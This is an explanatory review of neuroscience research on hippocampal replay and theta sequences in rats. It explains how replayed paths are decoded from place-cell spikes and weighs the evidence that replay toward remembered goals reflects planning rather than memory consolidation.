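# Hippocampal Replay of Paths to Remembered Goals as Evidence of Planning

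## What are replay and theta sequences, and what would make them plans?

In hippocampal replay, brain cells that fired one after another as an animal walked a path fire again in order, usually much faster, while the animal is not walking that path. The hippocampus is a structure deep in each side of the mammalian brain, and both people and rats need it for normal memory of places and events. Researchers have studied replay mostly in rats, using fine electrodes that record dozens or even hundreds of single cells at once. They can reconstruct a path from the order in which the cells fire, and when a rat knows where the food is, the path often leads there. In a related pattern, the theta sequence, cells fire in an order that traces the path around a moving animal, from just behind it to just ahead.

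A replayed path that an animal could take next to somewhere it wants to go looks a lot like a plan, but researchers dispute whether it is one. In *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) found support for a role in both maintaining memories and making decisions, and proposed that replay's function changes with the task and how aroused the animal is. Van der Meer and Bendor are much more skeptical about planning in their review *Awake replay* (2025). They find only marginal evidence that replay in waking rodents guides the current decision, and favor the view that replay supports learning for later use.

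### One rat on a track

A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire mainly when the rat is in one part of an environment. That part is the cell's place field, which was typically about 16 cm across in one set of recordings. When a rat runs back and forth along a straight track for a drop of water at each end, one cell fires near the left end, another a little further along, and so on. Each run from left to right therefore makes the cells fire in a fixed order over a few seconds. In a different room, the same cells' fields are arranged differently, so an experimenter can tell sequences from the two rooms apart.

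While the rat runs or actively explores, the voltage in the tissue around the cells rises and falls about eight times a second. This theta rhythm (6–12 Hz) fades when the rat sits still. The firing of place cells shifts relative to the rhythm, a pattern called phase precession, which *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* (Drieu and Zugaro, 2019) describes in detail. When the rat enters a cell's field, the cell fires late in the theta cycle. It fires a little earlier on each following cycle, and by the time the rat is leaving the field, it fires near the cycle's start.

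Suppose that cells A, B and C have overlapping fields in that order along the track, and that the rat is inside all three. It is about to leave A's field, so A fires early in the cycle. It is halfway through B's field, so B fires next, and it has just entered C's, so C fires last. The cells fire in the order A, B, C within about an eighth of a second, matching the order of the places from just behind the rat to just ahead of it. This is a theta sequence, and the next cycle produces another slightly further along the track. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *Theta phase precession in hippocampal neuronal populations* (1996), measured time compression of up to ten to one. At that rate, the sequence covers in a tenth of a second a stretch of track that the rat takes a second to cross.

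The order follows the direction of travel, even when the animal faces the other way. In the experiment reported in *Reversed theta sequences of hippocampal cell assemblies during backward travel* (2014), rats rode backward on a model train. Their place fields stayed where they were, but the order of firing within the theta cycle flipped, so that the sequence still ran toward the places the rat was about to reach. Theta sequences do, then, contain a prediction. (It is a modest one. A passenger who knows where the train is heading has not thereby chosen the destination.)

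When the rat stops to drink at the end of the track, the theta rhythm gives way to occasional sharp-wave ripples. These are bursts of fast oscillation, at roughly 140–250 Hz, that last around a tenth of a second and occur mostly during sleep, rest, grooming and eating. Many place cells fire during a ripple, often in the order of their fields along the track, and this ordered firing is called replay. A replay typically takes 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers the path about twenty times faster than the rat did, according to Ólafsdóttir and colleagues. REM sleep is an exception. In *Temporally structured replay of awake hippocampal ensemble activity*, Louie and Wilson (2001) found that sequences during REM sleep run at about the pace of the original experience.

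In forward replay, place cells fire in the same order as they did on the run, and in reverse replay they fire in the opposite order. Researchers can tell a reverse replay of a rightward run from a forward replay of a leftward one, though both trace a path from right to left, because most place cells on a track fire strongly in only one direction of travel. The two runs therefore involve largely different cells. In a reverse replay of the rightward run, the rightward cells fire from right to left, an order that running never produces.

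Replays also differ in which place they depict. A local replay depicts the animal's immediate surroundings, while a remote one depicts somewhere else, such as the far end of the track or another enclosure. Karlsson and Frank recorded rats that paused while exploring one environment and replayed paths through a separate one they had explored before. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, cites that result against the idea that replay just reflects what the animal currently sees. He also admits that "replay", though still the usual term, is a poor name, since some of these sequences join separate experiences into a path the animal never walked.

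### From sleeping rats to waking ones

The idea of replay began as a theory of memory. In models that go back to David Marr in 1971 and György Buzsáki in 1989, an experience quickly forms a fragile trace in the hippocampus. Bursts of activity during later sleep either stabilise the trace or pass it to the neocortex, the brain's slower-learning outer layer.

Pavlides and Winson showed in 1989 that hippocampal cells that were active during exploration also fired more in the sleep that followed. This left open whether the activity was as organised as a memory. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) tested this in *Reactivation of Hippocampal Ensemble Memories During Sleep*. They recorded 50 to 100 cells at once in each of three rats during about 20 minutes of sleep, then a task, then about 20 more minutes of sleep. Pairs of cells with overlapping place fields fired together more often in the sleep after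 the task than in the sleep before it. Pairs that were active in the task but had fields in different places showed no such increase. The effect was stronger during ripples than between them, and it faded with a time constant of about 12 minutes. Wilson and McNaughton proposed that the hippocampus "played back" its states so that the information could move gradually to the neocortex. Later work examined longer sequences, and in 2002 Lee and Wilson found that activity during slow-wave sleep included compressed versions of whole runs along a track.

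Replay during sleep had little to do with planning, because a sleeping rat is not choosing where to go next. Then in 2006 Foster and Wilson reported replay in rats that were awake and had paused to eat at the ends of a track. The replay ran backwards along the path the rat had just taken, and it could appear after a single lap on a new track. Csicsvari, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *Place-selective firing contributes to the reverse-order reactivation of CA1 pyramidal cells*, found a similar tendency in rats exploring an open area, where cells fired in a different order before each ripple, so the effect did not depend on repeatedly running the same route.

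Diba and Buzsáki (2007) reported forward replay a year after Foster and Wilson's report, in *Forward and reverse hippocampal place-cell sequences during ripples*. They recorded three rats running back and forth for water and compared the firing order in each burst with the order of the fields on the track. Of 887 significant forward sequences, 841 came before the run, at the end of the track where it would start, while 395 of 464 significant reverse sequences came after the run, at the other end. The sequences also preserved distance, with longer gaps between the spikes of cells whose fields lay further apart. Diba and Buzsáki mainly discussed how this might serve memory, in particular by linking the items of a remembered sequence in both directions. They suggested only in their last sentence, using quotation marks, that the forward events might have a role in "planning" the upcoming path.

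### Planning now, planning for later, and remembering

Neuroscientists have borrowed much of their vocabulary for planning from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward. In the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto (2018), the chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines planning as a computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. The definition doesn't specify when the computation must happen, so Sutton and Barto divide planning by its timing.

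Decision-time planning starts when the agent meets a situation and ends when it chooses an action. The usual example is a chess program that searches through continuations before each move and typically discards its calculations afterward. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience away from the moment of choice to improve its stored values or habits, so that when a choice comes up it only has to look up the answer.

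A small example in the same chapter shows how much background planning can help. A simulated agent had to reach a goal in a maze of 47 squares. An agent that learned only from its real steps took about 25 attempts to become close to optimal. With five simulated steps after every real one, it took about five attempts, and with fifty it took three. The simulated steps were single moves drawn at random from squares the agent had already visited. They did not form a path, so background planning need not resemble an imagined journey.

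Consolidation is the strengthening and reorganisation of memories after the experience that formed them. Its product is a better or more durable memory, which may serve many later purposes or none. The three accounts lead to different expectations about replay:

| | When replay should occur | What it should depict | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time planning | Just before a choice, especially where thinking ahead pays | Options open to the animal from where it is, and their outcomes | A change in the very next choice |
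| Background planning | During any pause, after a reward, or in sleep | Whatever would most improve later behaviour, near or far | Better choices later, with no need for replay at that time |
| Consolidation | During rest and sleep after an experience | New, recent or important experiences | Memories that last longer and may come to depend less on the hippocampus |

A planning animal can replay one path and take another, because it may think a route through and decide against it. The top row is therefore not simply a prediction that the animal will take the path it has just replayed. In the model Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar present in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), a replay should make the replayed action more likely if the path turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. A match between replay and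 choice doesn't establish planning either, because, as they also note, an animal's intentions and history affect what it replays. A rat that has already settled on the left arm might replay the left arm for that reason alone.

The rows of the table also overlap. A path to food is worth considering, learning from and remembering, so finding one in a ripple favours none of the three accounts. A single event can also serve more than one purpose. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent can plan for the present choice and store the results for its next visit. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents a model in which ordinary principles of memory produce replay, with no aim of improving behaviour, but other brain systems could sometimes read out the result and use it to decide. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory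 preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people's replay before a choice was consistent with planning, while their replay after feedback was consistent with preserving memories. It is therefore better to ask whether replay in a particular task affects the choice that follows than whether replay in general is planning or memory.

### Layout, goal and route

Suppose an experimenter decodes a clear path from the rat's position to a food well during a ripple. The path could reflect knowledge of the layout, the identity of a goal, or a chosen route, and each interpretation requires different evidence.

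A rat knows the layout if it knows which places lead to which. This knowledge is the rat's world model, and the rat has it whether or not it wants anything. Almost any orderly replay draws on it, at least for the stretch of path replayed. A sequence that joins stretches the rat has never walked together is better evidence of this knowledge than a copy of an old run. But *The hippocampus as a generative model* cautions against treating such novelty as a signature of planning, since generating new sequences may also protect old memories from being overwritten or train the model for later use.

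Goal coding is more demanding. The food well has to figure in the sequence as the outcome the rat is now pursuing, and not merely as a familiar place or one where it once found food. Imagine a maze with food in one arm and water in the other, and a rat that is hungry on Monday and thirsty on Tuesday. The layout is the same on both days, but the goal is not. If the replays run to the food arm just as often on Tuesday, it is hard to maintain that their endpoint is the rat's current goal. (Sutton and Barto's maze agent stores the reward for each step alongside the step's result, in one model. For animals it pays to keep the two apart, because wants can change overnight while the walls stay put.)

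A chosen route is more specific than a goal, since two corridors can lead to the same food. A sequence counts as a chosen route only if it follows one corridor because the rat has selected it, or if it helps cause that selection. In Sutton and Barto's terms, the layout belongs to the model that planning takes as input, and the route is part of the output.

Diba and Buzsáki's forward sequences may have depicted the path ahead without being plans. Their rats had water at both ends of the track and only one way to go from either, so a sequence toward the far end could reflect the layout, the goal or the route, and the task could not separate these. The split between forward sequences before a run and reverse sequences after it also has a simpler explanation than planning. Awake replay tends to start from the animal's current position, and a sequence that starts there and uses the cells active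 on that run can only go forward at the start of the run and in reverse at the end. Diba and Buzsáki thought that a simple model based on place fields might account for both.

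## How is a path read from brain cells, and how can the reading mislead?

Researchers decode a replay in two stages. While the rat runs, they measure how fast each place cell fires at each position. When the rat later sits still and a ripple occurs, they work out which positions best explain the spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) during the ripple. In this second stage, they assume that a cell represents the same place during a ripple as it did during the run.

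### From spikes to a path

The standard tool is a Bayesian decoder. For each short window of time, it calculates how probable every position is:

P(x | n) ∝ P(x) × ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^(nᵢ) × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x))

Here x is a possible position, n is the list of spike counts in the window, and nᵢ is the count for cell i. The rate at which cell i fired when the rat really was at x is fᵢ(x), and τ is the length of the window. P(x) is the prior, the probability of x before looking at the spikes, and is usually the same for every position. The symbols ∏ and Σ mean multiplying and adding over all the cells. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to one. The formula assumes that each cell's spikes scatter randomly around its average rate (a Poisson process) and that, at a given position, the cells fire independently.

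In this example, the window is 20 ms and two places have equal priors. Cell A fires at 20 Hz (20 spikes a second) in place 1 and at 2 Hz in place 2, and cell B does the reverse. In this window, A fires once and B stays silent. The two cells' rates add up to 22 Hz in either place, so the exponential term is the same for both places and cancels out. Only the ratio of A's rates remains, 20 to 2, so the spike favours place 1 by 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. A second spike from A would raise the odds to 100 to 1, while a spike from B instead would bring them back to even.

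A 100 ms ripple can be divided into ten windows of 10 ms, a window length that Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe as common. Decoding the windows one by one produces a grid with time along one side, position along the other and a probability in each square. If the most probable squares form a diagonal band, the decoded position has moved along the track. The usual test fits a straight line to the grid and scores the line by how much probability lies close to it. The slope gives the speed, so a line that advances 6 cm per window represents 6 metres a second.

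A decoder returns some position even for noise, so researchers need rules for choosing which bursts to decode. Most look for the ripple rhythm, or for moments when the cells' combined firing rises well above average, often by three standard deviations. Many add further conditions. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) counted a burst only if the rat was moving slower than 2 cm a second and the burst lasted between 65 ms and a second. It then kept the longest stretch in which the decoded position moved less than 20 cm from one window to the next.

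Researchers also need to know how often a path would appear by chance, so they scramble the data and decode it again. In a cell-identity shuffle, cell A's spikes might be paired with cell F's place field. In a place-field shuffle, each field is shifted along the track by a random distance. Researchers run a hundred or more shuffles to see what scores arise without replay, and they typically count an event as replay if its score is higher than 95% of the shuffled scores.

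### Discarded events and weak tests

Strict selection rules can discard most of the data. Krause and Drugowitsch (2022), in *A large majority of awake hippocampal sharp-wave ripples feature spatial trajectories*, reanalysed 2,956 ripples that Pfeiffer and Foster had recorded from four rats in an open arena two metres square. The earlier rules, which required a minimum distance from start to end and no large jumps, had accepted 23.7% of them. A path that is short or stays in one place fails such rules however clear it is. The events that pass are the long, smooth ones that look most like journeys, so the selection can make replay look more like travel planning.

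The result can also depend on the choice of shuffle. In *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, Wu and Wei (2026) searched 6,749 ripples from sleep before the run for "preplay", sequences along a track that the rat has not yet visited. When they shuffled the order of the time windows, the real events looked more sequential than chance. When they shuffled cell identities or place fields instead, the difference disappeared. Place cells tend to fire in bursts, so neighbouring windows resemble each other whether or not the rat is replaying anything. Shuffling the windows removes that resemblance, which may make the test too easy to pass.

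The error rate of these tests is hard to measure because there is no independent record of what a rat replayed. In *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem with five rats that ran on two new tracks. They first used the order of firing to identify replays of either track. Then they ignored the order and, using only cells with fields on both tracks, checked whether the active cells' firing also fitted the identified track better than the other. Real events tended to pass this check, while events from scrambled data did not.

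The researchers also used scrambled data to estimate the error rate. With the threshold set at 5%, an average of 7.5% of scrambled awake events passed as replays of a given track, as did 8.7% of those from later rest. Another common method, which correlates the order of the spikes with the order of the fields, let through about 17% when it counted every spike in a burst as separate evidence. Even a 7.5% error rate matters. If 1,000 candidates include 200 true replays and the test finds them all, but 7.5% of the other 800 also pass, then 60 of the 260 events that pass are false, almost a quarter.

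Takigawa and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to give every method the same 5% error rate. Shuffling the time windows then performed worst as a single test, but it was useful when combined with a place-field shuffle. When awake events had to beat both shuffles, 35% of candidates were accepted, compared with 32% for a single shuffle, and the accepted events matched their tracks at least as well. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay* (2017) likewise found that adding a temporal shuffle reduced spurious results more than any other change.

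To support a claim about planning, researchers usually have to compare replays as well as detect them, for instance by testing whether more replayed paths lead to the goal than to other places. Van der Meer, Kemere and Diba, in *Progress and issues in second-order analysis of hippocampal replay*, call such comparisons second-order, and *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* (2021) warns that uneven behaviour can bias them. If a rat runs to the left arm twice as often as to the right, the researcher has twice as much data on the left arm's place fields and may detect left replays more reliably. This problem is especially likely in goal experiments, because a rat that knows where the food is tends to go there.

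### Decoders with movement built in

The standard decoder starts afresh in every window. A state-space decoder carries its estimate forward and combines it with a rule about how the position can move. In place of the flat prior, window t gets

P(xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) × P(xₜ₋₁ | earlier spikes)

where the sum runs over every position the path could have occupied one window before. Because neighbouring windows now support one another, the windows can be very short.

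Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, used windows of 2 ms and three movement rules. The position could stay put, move continuously at up to about 25 metres a second, or jump anywhere, and the decoder estimated which rule fitted best at each moment. It also used spikes that researchers could not confidently assign to a single cell, which standard methods throw away, by relating the shape of each spike directly to position. (Gillespie and colleagues also used this approach to compare replay with rats' choices.)

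The decoder found a spatially coherent stretch in 86% of 25,844 ripples from ten rats on a W-shaped track, but only 17% included the fast, continuous movement that earlier studies had looked for. The most common kind of event moved slowly, at speeds closer to a rat's real movement, and many others stayed in one place. If most replay is like this, most of it does not represent a route to a destination. The slow events lasted a median of 73 ms, and even at a metre a second, a path would cover only about 7 cm in that time.

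However, the decoder's rule about movement can make a path appear to move or stay still when the spikes don't show that. If one cell fires for the near end of a corridor and another fires for the far end 20 ms later, a rule that favours small steps will tend to fill in the corridor between them, even if no cell for those positions has fired. Denovellis and colleagues tested for such effects in two recording sessions. When they completely broke the link between spikes and positions, the decoder could classify only 9% of ripples, against 89% across the real data. A gentler shuffle kept the local grouping of spikes but scrambled the larger layout. It still left 71% and 63% of ripples coherent in the two sessions, compared with 99% and 95% before shuffling, so coherence over a short stretch is weak evidence of replay.

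Wu and Wei also question the stationary events. They analysed recordings from four rats on a straight track and estimated the speed and randomness of each event from its spikes, whereas Denovellis and colleagues had set the movement rules by hand. In the awake recordings, 53% of ripples contained more than 50 ms of apparent stillness, but so did 44% to 56% of events in the shuffled data. A little under half of awake ripples had a clear moving stretch, and these events averaged 4.7 metres a second, about nine times the rats' running speed. This supports the older view that replay is fast, at least on a straight track.

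Wu and Wei suspect that uneven coverage by place fields produces some of the false stillness. The exponential term in the decoder makes this possible. Suppose that ten cells like A have fields in place 1 and only one cell like B has its field in place 2. The rates then add up to 202 Hz in place 1 and 40 Hz in place 2. A 20 ms window with no spikes favours place 2 by about 25 to 1, because so few of the recorded cells would have fired there. Several such windows in a row would look like a replay that lingers in place 2.

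### Random walks and momentum

Even a well-decoded path may not be heading anywhere in particular. Stella, Baracskay and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion*, let four rats chase scattered food pellets around a circular arena 1.2 metres across, then recorded ripples while the rats rested in a separate box. They measured how the distance between two points on a replayed path grew with the time between them, using the relation

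distance ∝ time^α

A straight path at a steady speed has an α of 1, since it covers twice the distance in twice the time. In Brownian diffusion, where collisions keep knocking a particle in random directions, α is 0.5, and the particle needs four times as long to get twice as far. The replays had an α near 0.5, unlike the rats' own movements. The replays also started almost anywhere in the arena, and those that started near its centre showed no preferred first direction.

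Krause and Drugowitsch got a different result in awake rats. They compared five descriptions of each ripple. Momentum, in which the path tends to keep its speed and heading from one moment to the next, accounted for 84.9% of ripples, and diffusion accounted for 4.8%. Because a decoder that assumes momentum might detect it where there is none, they also decoded the paths under the diffusion rule and applied Stella and colleagues' measure. The exponent was still above 0.5 in every session. They conclude that awake replay and sleep replay probably have different mechanisms.

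The tasks also differed, which may explain much of the disagreement. Stella and colleagues' rats had no fixed goal, whereas the rats in Krause and Drugowitsch's data kept returning to a known food well. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023), a simulated animal that had explored an open space evenly, with no rewards, produced replays with an exponent close to 0.5. Stella himself asked, "How is randomness affected when the rat has an intention?" in *Memories of movement are replayed randomly during sleep*, a news item from ISTA, the Austrian institute where the team worked.

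Part of the apparent randomness in sleep may also come from averaging different kinds of events. Wu and Wei point out that for a path with steady speed λ and random jitter σ, the mean squared distance after time t is (λt)² + σ²t. This reduces to Brownian diffusion only when λ is zero. Their clearly moving events had exponents of 0.89 awake and 0.75 in sleep, against 0.49 for simulated diffusion. When they pooled all sleep ripples, including stationary ones, the exponent fell to 0.57, which looks like diffusion even though the moving events did not move diffusively. Their track had only one dimension, so this does not overturn the finding from the open arena.

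Momentum in a replayed path does not show that the path was planned, because it could come from something as simple as firing-rate adaptation, the mechanism explored in *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* (2026). Cells that have just fired become harder to excite, which pushes the activity onward from where it has been. Diffusion does not rule out planning either, because a planner can search by sampling at random. Stella and colleagues suggest that random paths could let the hippocampus generate possible future choices.

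Calling a replay directed requires comparing it with where the rat goes next, and the discarded events affect this comparison too. In Pfeiffer and Foster's task, rats alternated between searching for food in an unpredictable well and returning to a fixed home well. Among the events that the old rules accepted, replayed paths tended to match the rat's next path both at home and away from it. When Krause and Drugowitsch included every event that their method identified as a path, replayed paths still tended to match the next path away from home, where the rat's next destination was often the home well. They no longer did so at home, where the rat could not know which well would have food.

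## What did recordings show about paths to a remembered goal?

The home-well recordings that Krause and Drugowitsch reanalysed are also the best-known evidence that replay is planning. They come from *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). The rats could go anywhere in an open arena, unlike those on Diba and Buzsáki's track, but for half of the task they had good reason to go to one particular place.

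### One home among 36 wells

The arena floor was two metres square and had a grid of 36 identical wells, any of which the experimenter could silently fill from below with chocolate milk. In the first half of each trial, the rat had to find milk in a well it could not predict. After it drank there, the milk was back at the home well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. No signal marked the second half of the trial, so the rat had to remember where the home well was and that it was time to return there.

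The rats reached the home well faster and by shorter paths than they reached the random wells, even though the shortest possible routes were matched in length. They evidently remembered where the home well was, and could not see or smell which well was full.

Pfeiffer and Foster used a different random well on each of the first 19 trials of each day. The rat therefore started towards that day's home from a new place every time, so a replay leading home from there could not be a copy of a practised return. The replay could still combine familiar pieces, because the rats had trained in the arena for more than a week.

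Pfeiffer and Foster recorded four rats on two days each, with 103 to 250 active cells per session. They selected 144 to 373 "trajectory events" per session, 2,028 in all, using rules that required at least 40 cm from start to end. The events lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Pfeiffer and Foster then separated the events that began while the rat was at home from those that began elsewhere.

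Replays that began away from home are more informative than those that began there, because awake replay tends to start from the animal's position and a replay that starts at home will represent home whatever the rat wants. The replays that began elsewhere ended at the home well more often than at any other, and when home moved on the second day, the most common endpoint moved with it. Home was also over-represented in the first 19 trials alone. The rats had spent more time at some of the other wells, but replays did not favour those, so time spent in a place does not explain the result. The distribution of place fields does not explain it either.

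To compare each replay with the rat's movements, Pfeiffer and Foster drew rings around the rat's position at 2 cm intervals, starting 15 cm away. On each ring, they measured the angle between the points where the replayed path and the rat's own path crossed it. For replays that occurred while the rat paused away from home, the angles clustered around zero when the replay was compared with the path the rat took next, and were more spread out when it was compared with the path the rat had just taken. The replays did not simply depict whatever lay in front of the rat, since the rats showed no tendency to face home during these pauses and the replays fitted the next path better than the direction of the head.

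Sometimes a rat left a random well and went somewhere other than home. Replays before these trips also matched the next path better than the previous one, and they represented home less than replays before trips home did. This is probably the most telling result in the paper, because home was in the same place and had supplied the same milk in both cases, but the rat's next destination differed.

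Later work from Foster's own laboratory, however, weakens the comparison between future and past paths. Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that for three seconds after a rat stops, its replays tend not to follow the path it has just run. Their model reproduces this with fatigue in recently active cells, the same kind of mechanism that can give replay its momentum. Replays might therefore fit the future path better than the past one partly because the past one is temporarily hard to replay. In an earlier version of the work, *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay* (2024), the rats sometimes went back the way they had come. Early in the pauses before they did so, the replays depicted entirely different paths from the past and future ones.

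Fatigue does not explain why replays should end at home, but it may explain one of Pfeiffer and Foster's control results. When the rat was at home, its replays showed little of the random well where it had just drunk. Pfeiffer and Foster took this as a sign that replay favours places that matter for the task. But the rat had also just run home from that well, so fatigue would make replay of it less likely whether or not the well mattered.

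### When the barriers move

In an empty arena the best way home is roughly a straight line, so the endpoint nearly determines the route. Pfeiffer and Foster acknowledged not knowing whether replay could find a way around obstacles. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, tested this in a smaller arena, 90 cm square, with nine wells. Before each session they chose a new home well and placed barriers in six of 12 slots, which allows 924 arrangements. The barriers were rows of thin, clear rods that a rat could see and smell through but not cross. Some rats went through more than 90 sessions.

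Widloski and Foster broke each replay into short steps and gave the replay a high score if steps near a barrier ran alongside the barrier, and a low score if they ran into it. They then scored the same replays against the 923 barrier arrangements not used in that session. In 27 of 31 sessions with barriers, the real arrangement scored better than 95% of the others. Chance would produce that result in one or two sessions. The replays adapted to the barriers early in the session, and the effect did not depend on which way the rat was facing. It extended almost 18 cm from the barriers.

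Only 5.7% of the candidate events in this experiment passed the test for replay, so the strictness of the selection is a fair concern. Widloski and Foster therefore also analyzed all the candidates, without picking out events that looked like journeys. For pairs of places, they measured the typical delay between activity representing one place and activity representing the other. The delay was longer when a barrier stood between the two places.

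The rats' place fields mostly stayed the same across barrier arrangements, which is evidence against the possibility that the place cells formed a new map for each arrangement and replay automatically followed it. Between neighbouring sessions, 58% of comparisons of single cells met the criterion for stability, as did 87% of comparisons of the whole population's activity at a given spot. Decoding the replays with place fields from a neighbouring session gave largely the same paths. The cells that did change seemed to respond to the barriers, since their fields tended to return to their earlier pattern when a barrier was moved back.

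So the cells mostly kept representing the same locations, while the replays changed to reflect which locations were connected. Widloski and Foster suggest that the connections between place cells may store the current layout, although other brain areas might supply it instead. Some replays did go through barriers, as did a minority of replays in a simulated network whose connections retained traces of the old layout.

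This is good evidence that replay uses an up-to-date world model, but weaker evidence of choice, because a barrier rules out certain paths whether or not the rat intends to take them. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes simulated replays that also adapted when the barriers moved and never crossed one. The model needed only the barriers' current locations to produce these replays and did not have to select a route to a goal.

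Widloski and Foster did find a link with behaviour. Replays that began at random wells ended at the home well more often than at other wells, and a rat was more likely to visit the home well after such a replay than without one. But attention to the task could produce both the replay and the visit. Evidence that the rat had chosen a route would also require two open routes around a barrier to the same well, and replays that match the route the rat then takes.

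*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* reanalyzes these recordings for another possible sign of planning. People who played a similar maze game on a computer took longer to set off when the goal was further away, as if they were working out a longer route. The time rats spent at the previous well was not related to the distance to the goal. This isn't strong evidence against planning in rats, because they also spend time at the well drinking.

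### Paths the rat had never run

In 2010 Anoopum Gupta, David Redish and colleagues reported that rats in a figure-eight maze replayed paths they had never taken. The rats always ran up a central stem, turned left or right at the top and stopped at feeding stations on the way round. IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*, a summary from the US training programme that supported Gupta, describes replays that ran straight from the top left corner to the top right, a shortcut no rat had taken. The rats had run from the stem to each corner separately, and the replay joined one of these stretches in reverse to the other in forward order.

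The same rats often replayed paths that they had not run recently. In some sessions they had to turn left every time, and in others right every time. A rat that had made only left turns in the first session and was now making only right turns was more likely to replay the left half of the maze while it paused at the right-hand feeder. Recent experience doesn't explain this, and neither does planning the next lap, at least in any simple sense, because the task now required a right turn. In a thesis on this work, *Behavioral Correlates of Hippocampal Neural Sequences*, Gupta (2011) suggested that replay helps to build and maintain a "cognitive map", an internal representation of how the environment fits together. A rat would use such a map to plan, but the map itself would not be a plan.

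Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, looked for sequences through a place where the rat had never been. Four rats ran up and down the stem of a T-shaped track while a see-through barrier kept them out of both arms. The experimenter then put rice at the end of one arm, in view of the rat, for at least ten minutes. Afterwards the rat rested for an hour or more in a separate enclosure. The experimenter removed the barrier only after this rest and let the rat run along the arms. This run supplied the place fields needed to interpret the activity during the rest.

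Of 1,628 bursts during that rest, 120 (7.37%) matched the order in which cells would later fire along the arm with the rice, against 4.86% expected by chance. Matches for the other arm were close to chance, at 4.41%. Matches for the arm with the rice had also been close to chance during a rest period before the rats saw the track. When the barrier came down, all four rats turned first towards the arm where they had seen food. They had apparently formed some representation of that arm by looking at it, and the food accounted for the difference between the two arms.

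The effect is small. Chance would produce about 79 matches among 1,628 bursts, and the four animals together had about 40 more than that. The journal's reviewers twice raised the small effect as a concern and asked for a Bayesian decoder to check the result. In the three rats with enough cells, the decoder gave similar figures, 7.64% for the cued arm and 4.78% for the other. Both methods compared the data with shuffled cell identities. The sleep "preplay" in Wu and Wei's data failed this kind of test.

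The reviewers also objected to the interpretation. The paper's original title said that the hippocampus "constructs desired paths", but the sequences ran in reverse about as often as forward (7.80% and 6.93% of bursts). If their function was to represent the way to the food, more of them should have run forward. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues removed "desired paths" from the title and withdrew the direct claim about planning. They still suggest that the hippocampus might simulate a route in forward order and then evaluate it in reverse.

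The reverse sequences don't rule out planning, since a planner can search backward from a goal. But without a forward bias, the sequences themselves no longer show any sign that they concern getting to the food. The timing doesn't suggest a decision either, because the rats were resting in a box long before they had any choice to make, so any planning in these sequences was background planning.

### The argument for planning

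Put together, these experiments support an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. When a rat pauses away from home, its replays lead from its current position to the place it needs to reach more often than to other places. If that place moves from one day to the next, the endpoint of the replays moves too.
2. The replayed path resembles the path the rat is about to take, even when the rat is about to go somewhere other than home.
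3. The replays cannot all be copies of earlier runs, because they lead home from new starting points, go around newly placed barriers and join stretches that the rat has never run together.
4. So, before the rat moves, its hippocampus assembles a workable path to its current goal from knowledge of the layout.
5. The rat needs such a path at just that moment, and the best explanation of why one appears is that the rat uses it to decide where to go.
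6. Replay in these tasks is therefore decision-time planning.

The argument is good, and it doesn't require every replay to be a plan. Its third premise is the most secure. The fourth combines results from different tasks, and some fit it badly. Gupta's shortcuts did not lead to a place the rat was about to visit, and the sequences through the unvisited arm came from rats at rest. Widloski and Foster's experiment comes closest to supporting the whole premise by itself because it had both changing barriers and a remembered goal.

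Recordings alone cannot establish the fifth premise, that the rat uses the path represented in its hippocampus. When Pfeiffer and Foster speculated about how the planning might work, they proposed that a replay might strengthen the links between places along a route and the value of going there, or the action to take, and that the rat could draw on those links as it ran. That is closer to learning just before a journey than to comparing several routes and picking one. Another explanation involves no immediate choice: replay at home may build a map that will help the rat get back later. In an analysis of another task with home and away wells, *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* found that cells' firing maps changed at the places where those cells had fired during replay at the home well.

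The design of the 2013 task creates a separate problem for the first premise. The home well was the rat's next destination, but it was also the place that had most reliably given it milk. This difference in reward was largest in the 19 trials that matter most for the planning argument. By the end of them, the home well had given milk about 20 times, and no random well had given it more than once. If replay simply favours places where the rat has often been rewarded, it will favour home, even from new starting points and after home has moved to another well the next day. Widloski and Foster's task has the same problem, because their home well also stayed in the same place for a whole session.

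Pfeiffer and Foster's controls address some related explanations but not this one. They showed that time spent at a well does not account for the preference, but the wells where the rats lingered had not been rewarded as home had. The comparison with the previous random well shows at most that a single recent reward isn't enough to produce the preference.

Replay before the trips that did not lead home is harder to explain by reward history, which did not favour one kind of trip over the other. If replay only reflected past reward, the representation of home should not weaken just before the rat goes somewhere else. However, that representation was reduced rather than absent before those trips, and Pfeiffer and Foster sorted the trips by what the rats did, not by an experimental manipulation. A lapse of attention could both weaken the replay of home and send the rat elsewhere.

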